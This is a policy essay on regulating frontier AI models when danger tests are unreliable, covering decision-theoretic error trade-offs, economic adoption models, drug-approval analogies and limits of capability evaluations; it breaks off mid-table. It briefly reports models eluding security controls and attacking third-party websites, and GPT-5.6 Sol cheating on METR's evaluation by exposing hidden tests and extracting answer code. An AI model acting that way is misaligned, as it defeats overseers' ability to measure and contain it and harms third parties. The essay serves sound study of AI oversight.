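# Regulating AI models without reliable tests of danger: broad bans, permissive rules and size thresholds

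## What a regulator has to decide before danger can be measured

Many laws on artificial intelligence govern particular uses, such as scoring loan applicants or reading medical scans. In recent years governments have also begun to write rules for the underlying models, especially frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of data. It can write prose, produce computer code and do many other things that its developer did not specify in advance. Some of those things could help people do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Regulators would like to stop the dangerous models and leave the rest alone, but they cannot yet reliably tell which are which.

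Without a reliable test of danger, a rule broad enough to stop the dangerous models also blocks many safe ones (false positives), while a rule that lets the safe models through also admits some that later prove dangerous (false negatives). Making the rule stricter or looser mostly exchanges one error for the other. With a good test, a regulator could reduce both at once.

Suppose a developer tells a national regulator that it wants to release a new model, Kestrel, next month. Kestrel is good at finding flaws in software, and in the developer's own trials it broke into four of ten practice networks. Nobody knows whether more skilful prompting would have raised that to nine, or whether a real company's security staff would have stopped every attempt. Hospitals want Kestrel so that they can find their own flaws before criminals do. Refusing the release would leave hospitals with flaws they could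 have repaired if Kestrel was harmless, while allowing it would also give Kestrel to criminals if it was dangerous. The regulator can order more tests, but if they are as unreliable as the first ones, they may not resolve the doubt. It can limit the release to selected customers, which is often sensible, but it still has to guess how few to allow. A legislature has a harder task because it must set its rule before anyone has built Kestrel.

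The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The regulator facing Kestrel has to decide not only when to act but also where to draw the line between models.

### How developers build a model, and where a rule can act

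In pre-training, the first stage of development, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, also called weights) each time it makes a mistake. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An operation of that size is hard to hide, so a government can require developers to notify it or obtain a licence, or it can ban training above some amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. At this stage, however, there is no finished model to examine.

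In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of material and rewards the answers it wants. This is how a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. At this stage, a rule can require developers to test the model between rounds of training or to protect its weights, which can be stolen before release.

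The developer then builds a system around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as refusals learned in post-training, and others are outside it, such as filters that screen requests and answers or staff who suspend accounts. The surrounding software can also make the model more capable by giving it tools, memory and the means to carry out long tasks. Companies also run models internally before any outsider sees them, and a rule that takes effect only at public release does not cover that period.

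Developers release models in two main ways. One is to keep the model on computers they control and let customers send it requests. The developer can then watch for abuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the model, and a regulator can order it to do so. The other is to publish the weights. Anyone can then run the open-weight model privately, adapt it to a neglected language or study its faults, which is a large benefit to people who could never afford to train one. They can also train it to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copies. Abilities can spread from closed models too, through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger one.

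Over this sequence, the regulator learns more about the model but has less power to control it. Before pre-training, it can prevent any harm from the model but knows almost nothing about this particular one. A year after the weights become public, it may know a good deal but can do little about the model itself.

### What "dangerous model" is short for

A capability is something a model can do when someone pushes it to do its best. A propensity is something it tends to do without being pushed. Exposure covers who can reach the model, what tools they have, and how well the possible targets have defended themselves. Harm is the damage that follows, if any does. A model can easily have a lot of one and little of another. Kestrel on an isolated machine in a laboratory has all its capability and almost no exposure. Giving it to twenty vetted hospital security teams adds a little exposure. If it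 is offered through a public website, criminals will be among its users, but the operator will have logs and a way to ban them. If its weights are released openly, anyone can use it and remove its refusals. If the hospitals have repaired their software in the meantime, the same weights will do less damage than they would have done a year earlier.

A "dangerous model" is shorthand for a model that makes serious harm likely enough to matter in a certain setting, with certain users and safeguards. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, including the road layout and speed limits for a self-driving car. Work on frontier models typically looks at abilities that aren't tied to any one application, such as evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

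In their AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object to much of AI policy on the grounds that a model often lacks the information needed to tell whether a request is harmful. The text of a phishing email can be ordinary, because the malice is in the linked web page or attachment, which the model is not given. The only way for a developer to be certain that a model won't write phishing emails is to stop it writing emails. Biological weapons raise the same problem, since most of what an attacker would ask concerns ordinary laboratory biology. A model that refuses requests on so little information will turn away innocent people and still help some attackers, which is the regulator's dilemma at the level of a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model,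 in email scanners for example, and that regulators should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to that from existing models and tools.

They allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children. These are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to build the model to refuse to produce them. Cullen O'Keefe, a co-author of the 2023 paper discussed below, replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

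The objection is strong when every step of a misuse looks innocent, and it counts heavily against any law that treats danger as a fixed property of a model's weights. It has two limits. First, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, in which a person supplies the bad intention, and they say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had eluded security controls and attacked third-party websites. The setting mattered there too, since better containment might have stopped the models, but so did their capabilities and inclinations. Second, once the weights are public, the developer no longer chooses the setting, and a regulator deciding beforehand has to consider the worst setting that is reasonably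 likely. The regulator then has to rely mostly on capability, because there is little else on which to base the decision.

### Why developers learn what a model can do by testing it

The developer of a frontier model chooses its data, training objective and amount of computation, but does not design its abilities the way an engineer designs a bridge to bear a calculated load. The abilities come out of the training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that a developer discovers a system's abilities only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to reveal them. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called predicting the abilities of an untrained model "a fun guessing game". Both researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want development to halt where developers cannot justify the assumptions behind their tests, but one can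 accept their description of the problem without accepting that remedy.

Developers can forecast a model's average error on its training objective, which tends to fall smoothly as computation, data and parameters increase. But some particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear quite suddenly as models grew, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Either way, a regulator can't use a forecast of average error to answer the question about Kestrel and hospital networks.

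Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure for testing whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it succeeds, the developer holds back the release or adds protection. If it fails, people tend to assume that the model lacks the ability, but the evaluators may not have found the way to draw it out.

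Regulators of other products can conclude more from their tests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, compare AI tests with crash tests. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a collision at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, so one test covers a whole range of accidents that nobody has staged. They know of no comparable theory for deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models. They give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the regulator's test contained the word "help" and none of the safe ones did, a model could get a perfect score by reacting to that word, and still explain bomb-making to a child who asked without using it.

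Stanovsky and colleagues may draw the contrast a little too sharply, since, as they acknowledge, approved drugs still have side effects that no one can explain. But a drug trial works partly because its patients resemble the people who will later take the drug. Nobody can draw a representative sample of a general-purpose model's future users, some of whom will deliberately look for requests that the testers overlooked. AI systems also keep changing through further training and new tools, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

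### From a 2023 white paper to decisions about hacking

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early argument for regulating frontier models as a class in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some of them worked for companies that the proposed rules would cover. They defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They did not think the models then in use had such abilities, but they chose the word "could" because many of their proposals had to apply before anyone knew whether a given model did.

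Their case rested on three problems. First, dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and may surface only after release. Users found, for instance, that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. Second, misuse is hard to prevent, because people keep finding ways around safeguards and the same ability can be used for good or harm. Third, models spread through open release, theft or imitation. At that time, competitors commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. Each problem makes the others worse. If a developer overlooks a dangerous ability and publishes the model's weights, for example, the ability will be discovered too late to stop the model from spreading.

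Anderljung and colleagues therefore concluded that rules must apply during development, at release and afterwards. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and enforcement, possibly through licences. They warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly, and admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law. To find models that might meet it, they suggested starting with those trained using a very large amount of computation.

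Diab (2024), in *Too Dangerous to Deploy?*, found that the European Union's AI bill and a Canadian one both relied on someone being able to quantify a system's risk reasonably well in advance. He doubted that developers or auditors could do this, because people kept finding new ways to defeat safeguards and little was visible of a model's inner workings. He still favoured regulating immediately, because the uncertainty might last for years.

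By 2026, computer attacks had made the question a practical one. On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting a new model at the request of President Trump's administration, and hours later Anthropic announced that it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) called this government vetting unprecedented. In August the White House settled on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Trump still defended light rules in September, calling them necessary to stay ahead of China, according to Johnson (2026) in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*.

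In October China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, with possible limits on the overseas use of any language model deemed "world-leading". Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot then released models with weakened offensive abilities, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic postponed its latest model at the end of November to strengthen its safeguards, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the six-week delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

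## The cost of the two possible errors

The regulator facing Kestrel can make two mistakes, and decision theory has a simple way to compare them. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm that follows if the regulator permits a dangerous one, and B the benefit that people lose if the regulator blocks a safe one. Permitting the model then has an expected cost of p × H. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, because 1 − p is the chance that it was safe. Blocking is better when

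p × H > (1 − p) × B.

Adding p × B to both sides gives p × (B + H) > B, so the two choices break even at

p = B / (B + H).

If H equals B, the regulator should block a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If H is 99 times B, a 1% chance of danger is enough to block it. A regulator can therefore believe that nearly all models of some kind are harmless and still be right to block them all.

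B and H are both measured against what would have happened anyway, so B is small if hospitals can buy a tool almost as good as Kestrel, and H is small if criminals already have one. This difference in harm is the marginal risk that Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to measure. H also subtracts any good the dangerous model would have done. B and H must be in the same unit, so somebody has to decide how many repaired hospital networks are worth one hospital that attackers shut down. Permitting a dangerous model is the more visible mistake because its victims can complain, whereas usually nobody finds out that a blocked model was safe.

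### A hundred models and an imperfect test

Suppose developers bring the regulator 100 models, of which 3 are dangerous, and nobody can tell which. If B is the benefit lost by banning a safe model and H is the harm done by permitting a dangerous one, then banning all 100 loses 97B in benefits and permitting them all does 3H in harm. The two losses are equal when H is about 32 times B.

Suppose the regulator follows a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones (both figures are invented). On average, it will allow 0.6 of the 3 dangerous models and block 9.7 of the 97 safe ones, so the expected loss is 0.6H + 9.7B.

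| Harm from one dangerous model | Ban all | Permit all | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 2B | 97B | 6B | 10.9B |
| H = 32B | 97B | 96B | 28.9B |
| H = 200B | 97B | 600B | 129.7B |

Using the test is better than permitting everything when H is above about 4B, and better than the ban when H is below about 145B. When H is 32B, the test cuts the cost by more than two thirds. Economists call this saving the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to do by deciding with a piece of information than without it. Outside that range, even a free test is worth nothing, because the regulator should do the same thing whatever the result.

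The test flags about 12 models, of which only a fifth, or 2.4, are dangerous. A flagged model is therefore probably safe, but the regulator is still right to block it if H is more than about 4B. Among the 88 or so models that pass, roughly 1 in 146 is dangerous. That risk would be reassuringly low for most products, but by the break-even formula it is too high once H exceeds 145B.

So a ban can still be better than a fairly good test if the harm is large enough. At H = 1,000B, this test would have to catch about 97% of dangerous models to do better than banning everything. Reducing false alarms would not be enough, because the missed models alone would do 600B of harm on average. This arithmetic assumes that harm adds up model by model. If any one of the three dangerous models were enough to cause the same disaster, the regulator would care about the chance that at least one gets through,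 which is about 49% if the test's misses are independent.

A regulator can improve these odds by testing only a group in which dangerous models are more common. Legislators attempt this when they single out models by the amount of computation used in training.

### When nobody knows how common danger is

Real regulators don't know what share of models is dangerous. The standard advice from decision theory is to average over the possibilities. If the share is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5.9%, the average is 3%, and the choice between banning and permitting is the same as if the share were known to be 3%. But finding out which share is right would be valuable, even if the regulator still couldn't tell dangerous models from safe ones. At H = 32B, the better blanket rule has an expected loss of 96B when the share is unknown. A regulator who learned the share would permit everything if it were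 0.1% and ban everything if it were 5.9%, which would reduce the expected loss to about 49B.

Some people reject averaging when the probabilities are little better than guesses. One alternative is minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the loss from the choice that would have been best given the truth. For a single model, a ban risks a regret of B if the model is safe, and permission risks H if it is dangerous. Following the test risks 0.2H if the model is dangerous and 0.1B if it is safe. Once H exceeds 5B, the ban has the smallest maximum regret. At H = 32B, minimax regret therefore favours a ban, whereas averaging with a 3% share of dangerous models favours the test by a wide margin. Minimax regret ignores how rare dangerous models are, which makes it attractive to someone who has no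 idea of their share, but is a serious defect if some estimate is available.

A regulator can also hedge by permitting a limited release. If benefit and harm both rise in proportion to the number of customers, the regulator minimises the largest possible regret by allowing release to a share B / (B + H) of them, which is about 3% when H is 32B. But harm often doesn't rise in proportion, because one capable criminal may be enough to cause it.

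A third approach is the precautionary principle, a name used for two rather different ideas. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Anyone who averages over possible outcomes can accept that. The stronger version would block a technology until somebody shows it to be safe, which amounts to basing the decision on the worst case. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call such decision rules naïve. They argue that being able to imagine a horrific outcome does not justify the most restrictive response, and that anyone who imagines the worst should also consider how people would probably react to it.

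### Harm that cannot be undone, and the value of waiting

H depends on how soon somebody can stop the damage. If Kestrel runs on its developer's computers and the developer can withdraw it after a month of attacks, H might be 10B. If the weights are public and the attacks can go on for years, H might be 300B. The break-even probability is about 9% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. A regulator who is 2% sure that Kestrel is dangerous should allow the first release and refuse the second.

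Blocking a model is easier to reverse than allowing its release, since the regulator can lift the block the next year. Blocking can still cause permanent losses. If criminals break into a hospital that the model could have helped protect, lifting the block later won't undo the harm. Still, when one choice is harder to reverse than the other, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

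Delaying a decision is most useful when the choice between permission and refusal is close. Suppose a six-month delay would reduce Kestrel's benefit by a tenth and might reveal whether the model is dangerous. With p at 3% and H at 10B, the regulator should lean towards permission, and the delay is worthwhile only if it has about a one in three chance of settling the question. With H at 32B, permission and refusal are almost equally bad, and a chance of little more than one in a hundred is enough.

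Much therefore depends on where the information comes from. Researchers can get some of it without any release by developing better tests, but some comes only from use. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, and it arises on a small scale between a single model's training and its release. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can correct later. For AI, that would favour a model kept on the developer's servers over one whose weights are public.

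### Two economic models of slow adoption and trial release

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out badly. In their model, each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a "disaster", in which the new technology proves to have very harmful uses and some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

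A sector should switch when its current gain from the new technology exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster happening now, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the lasting damage. This is the break-even rule with a p that falls over time. Adoption should start in the sectors where damage would be smallest and speed up only when society is fairly sure that no disaster will come.

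In an illustrative example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to count lesser harms. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and that damage runs from one to five times a sector's output. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Their formula for learning helps explain the slow pace, since 20 years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to only about 8%.

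Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. One reason is that they assume damage is proportional to the technology's power, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. The other is that faster growth puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. When damage is small relative to output, the result reverses, and adoption should be faster when growth is faster.

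Acemoglu and Lensman say there is huge uncertainty about the values that determine the 40 to 60 years, so it should not be read as a forecast. The figure also depends on their assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If early use teaches people how to use it safely, there is a case for experiments in a few sectors, and if rules can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best. A model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which people learn by adopting, supports faster adoption as long as it can be reversed.

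Another of Acemoglu and Lensman's results, which depends less on the numbers, is that firms switch too early when they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector equal to the damage its firms ignore would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge. A simpler rule lets sectors with low potential damage choose freely and bars the rest until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation. However, because it restricts uses, it has to be enforced sector by sector, which is feasible for hospitals and banks but much less so for criminals who have a copy of the weights.

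*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, models how releasing an AI system can reveal how harmful it is. A developer can sell the system to everyone at once or try it first on a limited group (beta testing). A larger group improves the chance of discovering the harm, but the system can also do more harm during the trial. In the model, society does best with immediate release if uncertainty about the harm is low and with a trial first if it is high. Without regulation, developers skip the trial too often, partly because the harm falls mostly on other people and partly because, by assumption, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society.

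That optimism undermines the usual remedy of making developers pay for the damage they cause. In the model, liability works perfectly when developer and regulator agree about the risks. But a developer who expects no harm also expects to pay nothing, and so releases the system anyway. A tax on expected harm could correct for this if the regulator knew what the developer believed. It doesn't, and developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to pay less. The policy that works has two stages. The regulator either permits release or orders a trial, and after the trial it decides between wider release and withdrawal.

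Their recommendation has changed since the first version. In that version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that regulatory approval or mandatory testing was insufficient, and favoured a mixture of testing and limited liability. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* (2024), an account of that version from Rebelo's business school, gives their objections to simpler rules. Bans on applications in a high-risk tier miss harms from systems that looked low-risk, especially very novel ones. Testing everything wastes effort on trivial changes, which Rebelo compared to running a new clinical trial when only the colour of an aspirin has changed.

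The two-stage policy suits a model that stays on the developer's computers, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example. It suits open weights badly, because the second stage depends on withdrawal ending the harm, and people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them. A trial may also reveal little about deliberate misuse. Twenty hospitals using Kestrel would show how useful it is and what accidents it causes, but not what a criminal gang would do with it.

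### How far drug approval is a guide

Drug regulators can make the same two errors. They can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does, and the customary trial standard allows a 2.5% chance of the first error. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard would do patients the least expected harm. The best rate for the first error varied with the severity of the disease. It was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few good treatments, and below 2.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

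If the same reasoning holds for AI, a single pass mark for all models is a mistake, because the right one depends on how much people need the model and how much damage it could do. But a patient with pancreatic cancer stands to gain from the drug, bears most of its risk and can consent to taking it, while people whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using Kestrel may never have wanted the model.

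Carpenter and Ezell examined the wider analogy with the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An "FDA for AI" usually means approval regulation, in which the developer must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the product may go ahead. The tests matter because the regulator can refuse approval. The regulator generally sets a higher standard than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. The firm also has a reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next product.

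The system works for drugs under conditions that took a long time to establish. Each drug is a specific molecule, and thousands of patients take the same one, so the regulator can combine their experiences. Doctors know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often it does. Trials and sales are hard to hide, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. The United States government gained the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale in 1906, acquired a veto over new ones in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962.

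Frontier AI meets few of these conditions so far. Customers and other firms modify models after release, and it is unclear which modifications make a new product. In a preliminary essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) adds that too broad a definition can let dangerous models through, because inspectors with too many products to examine will overlook more. That weakens the assumption that a stricter rule at least reduces one of the two errors. Unlike a failed drug, which goes unused, a failed model can still be stolen and run. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that, five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study them further.

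AI may be easier to oversee in two respects. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect it, and the expense may keep the number of developers small. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet but could develop. They see enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles. The lack of indicators is the more fundamental problem, because even a regulator that could block any model would not know which ones to block.

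### Whether anyone can estimate p and H

For catastrophes, one can object that the calculation is meaningless because nobody knows the numbers. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two versions of this problem. In the first, which they take from the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. In the second, they cannot even complete the list. Testers look for the failures they have thought of, much as the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis left out a severe enough fall in house prices. There is also some market evidence for the objection. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers, whose business is to price risks, have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

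But a regulator who refuses to make estimates must still permit Kestrel or block it, and either choice assumes that p is above or below the break-even point. If H is 1,000 times B, permission makes sense only if the chance of danger is below about one in a thousand. Those who want permission should be ready to defend that claim or dispute the 1,000, and those who want a ban have to defend the claim that the chance is higher. Rough figures can be enough to decide. If p is between 2% and 10% and H is between 300B and 3,000B, a ban beats both permission and the imperfect test at every combination. If p could be anything from one in 100,000 to one in 20, the best option remains unclear for the same range of H.

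The reply is convincing if H has some limit. If H has no limit, any p above zero justifies a ban, and the formula no longer distinguishes a serious threat from a far-fetched one. For this reason, Carpenter warns against assigning an enormous loss to a single imagined event. The same reasoning could also justify allowing a model, since one can imagine a catastrophe that only that model would prevent. How to value extinction is also disputed, and better testing will not settle the dispute. Acemoglu and Lensman report that in a model by the economist Charles Jones, the decision whether to use AI depends on how averse people are to risk and on whether the value of extra consumption has an upper limit.

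Carpenter suggests beginning with description. Pharmacologists described different kinds of poisoning before they could count them, and he proposes something similar for harms that have not yet happened, such as working out in detail how an AI system might come to control a power grid and what range of damage would follow. He also thinks governments can start with light rules, such as registration and incident reports, and learn from them what stricter rules would need. He thinks AI policy may be easier to reverse than drug policy because fewer institutions have grown up around it. But he concedes that the most severe harms, if they come early, may be hard to escape from.

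## Why current tests cannot certify a model as safe

The worked example of a hundred models assumed a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones. Nobody knows the figure for real tests. Measuring it would take a large set of models already shown to be dangerous in some other way, and no such set exists. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of that meeting, concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Tests are much better at showing that a capability is present.

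### A danger test from end to end

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers choose a threat scenario and a proxy task that stands in for the harmful act, then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They score the model and compare the score with a threshold. Finally, somebody has to infer from the result how much harm the model could do outside the test.

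In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before launch, evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its threat scenario was an attacker who has already gained access to a company's network. The proxy task was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that runs from scouting the network to taking it over completely and that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. For elicitation, the testers explicitly told the model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI inferred that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on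 its own once it has access.

Three successes in ten attempts are enough for that conclusion, because no model gets through 32 steps of a break-in by luck. The seven failures are weak evidence against it, since a criminal can try again. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. A test like this can therefore give a regulator evidence for holding a model back.

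A failure is much harder to interpret. Mythos Preview failed AISI's other simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which involves computers that control industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck earlier, in ordinary office systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Anyone who had concluded from the first test that Mythos Preview lacked this ability would have been proved wrong within weeks or months.

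### Threats that nobody has turned into a test

As Barnett and Thiergart state, failing a proxy task is evidence of safety only if the model would have to succeed at something similar to do the harm. Suppose every practice network in Kestrel's trials can be entered only through a software flaw. If Kestrel fails, it might still be able to get into a real hospital's network by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

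Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to meet the condition for misuse if they work with specialists who understand the likely attackers as well as the attackers understand themselves. This is hard if the attacker is a government. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to meet the condition for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a route that no human had considered and that needs none of the skills tested.

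Testers also don't start from a good list of threats. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and other connected software. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The gaps are largest in public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Developers routinely quote their benchmark scores when they announce a model. The European Union's Code of Practice, which turns its AI Act into specific commitments for developers, lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that developers should consider when they assess large-scale risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six well-known benchmarks cover that list. The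 benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, too many to read, so experts labelled a sample of 597. The researchers then chose the language model whose labels best matched the experts' and used it to label the whole collection.

More than 100,000 of the questions had some bearing on a model's tendency to make things up. Only 31 concerned offensive hacking, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 concerned autonomy. Five categories had no questions at all:

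- evading human oversight
- self-replication and self-improvement
- automated AI research
- collusion with other AI systems
- failures of coordination, or conflict, with other AI systems

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four main risks. They found that 88.2% of the questions related to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyber attacks and 0.4% to loss of control. The figure for manipulation is generous because they treated made-up facts and social bias as components of manipulation. They also counted ordinary exam questions as tests for made-up facts, since a model can answer them wrongly.

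Prandi and colleagues studied general benchmarks and left out specialised tests such as AISI's simulated attacks, so their findings don't show that nobody tests for hacking or loss of control. But a regulator who received only a developer's scores on general benchmarks would learn almost nothing about the dangers that led legislators to regulate frontier models.

### Why a low score is only a lower bound

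Suppose the testers have a good proxy task and try twenty ways of getting Kestrel to do it, varying the prompts, the tools and the budget. Their score is the best result from those twenty, while Kestrel's full ability is the best result from all the methods that anyone could use. Trying more methods can't lower the best result, so the score is a lower bound on the ability, unless something inflated it, such as luck, cheating or answers the model saw during training. The testers can't tell from the score how much higher the ability is.

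The number of tokens a model may use can by itself make a large difference to its test results. When AISI tracks hacking ability over time, it limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old models with new ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It allows 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks, but Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and a criminal group with more money could keep the model running.

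Outside testers face further limits because the developer decides what they may see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Most outside testers get black-box access, which only lets them send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further.

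Each restriction can produce a false negative. If the developer leaves its filters on, testers who see a refusal may be unable to tell whether the model could have done the task. A cap on the number of requests leaves them with too few trials for a reliable result. If they can't train the model further, they can't find out what someone who stole its weights could do with it. Testers also need time to build tools for the particular model and to fix their own mistakes. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time and information would also reduce false positives, since testers could try to reproduce a surprising result before reporting it.

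The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when a model's abilities have jumped or when the release depends on the test. Developers have some reason to hesitate, because a tester with deep access could leak trade secrets, help someone steal the weights or misuse an unguarded version of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could probably manage these risks with the technical and legal precautions that other industries use for auditors.

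Even fairly good access comes with conditions. When METR (2026), a non-profit research organisation, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result. But it pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information, and it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

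### Scores that depend on how testers count

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it. The measurement failed for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways.

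| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
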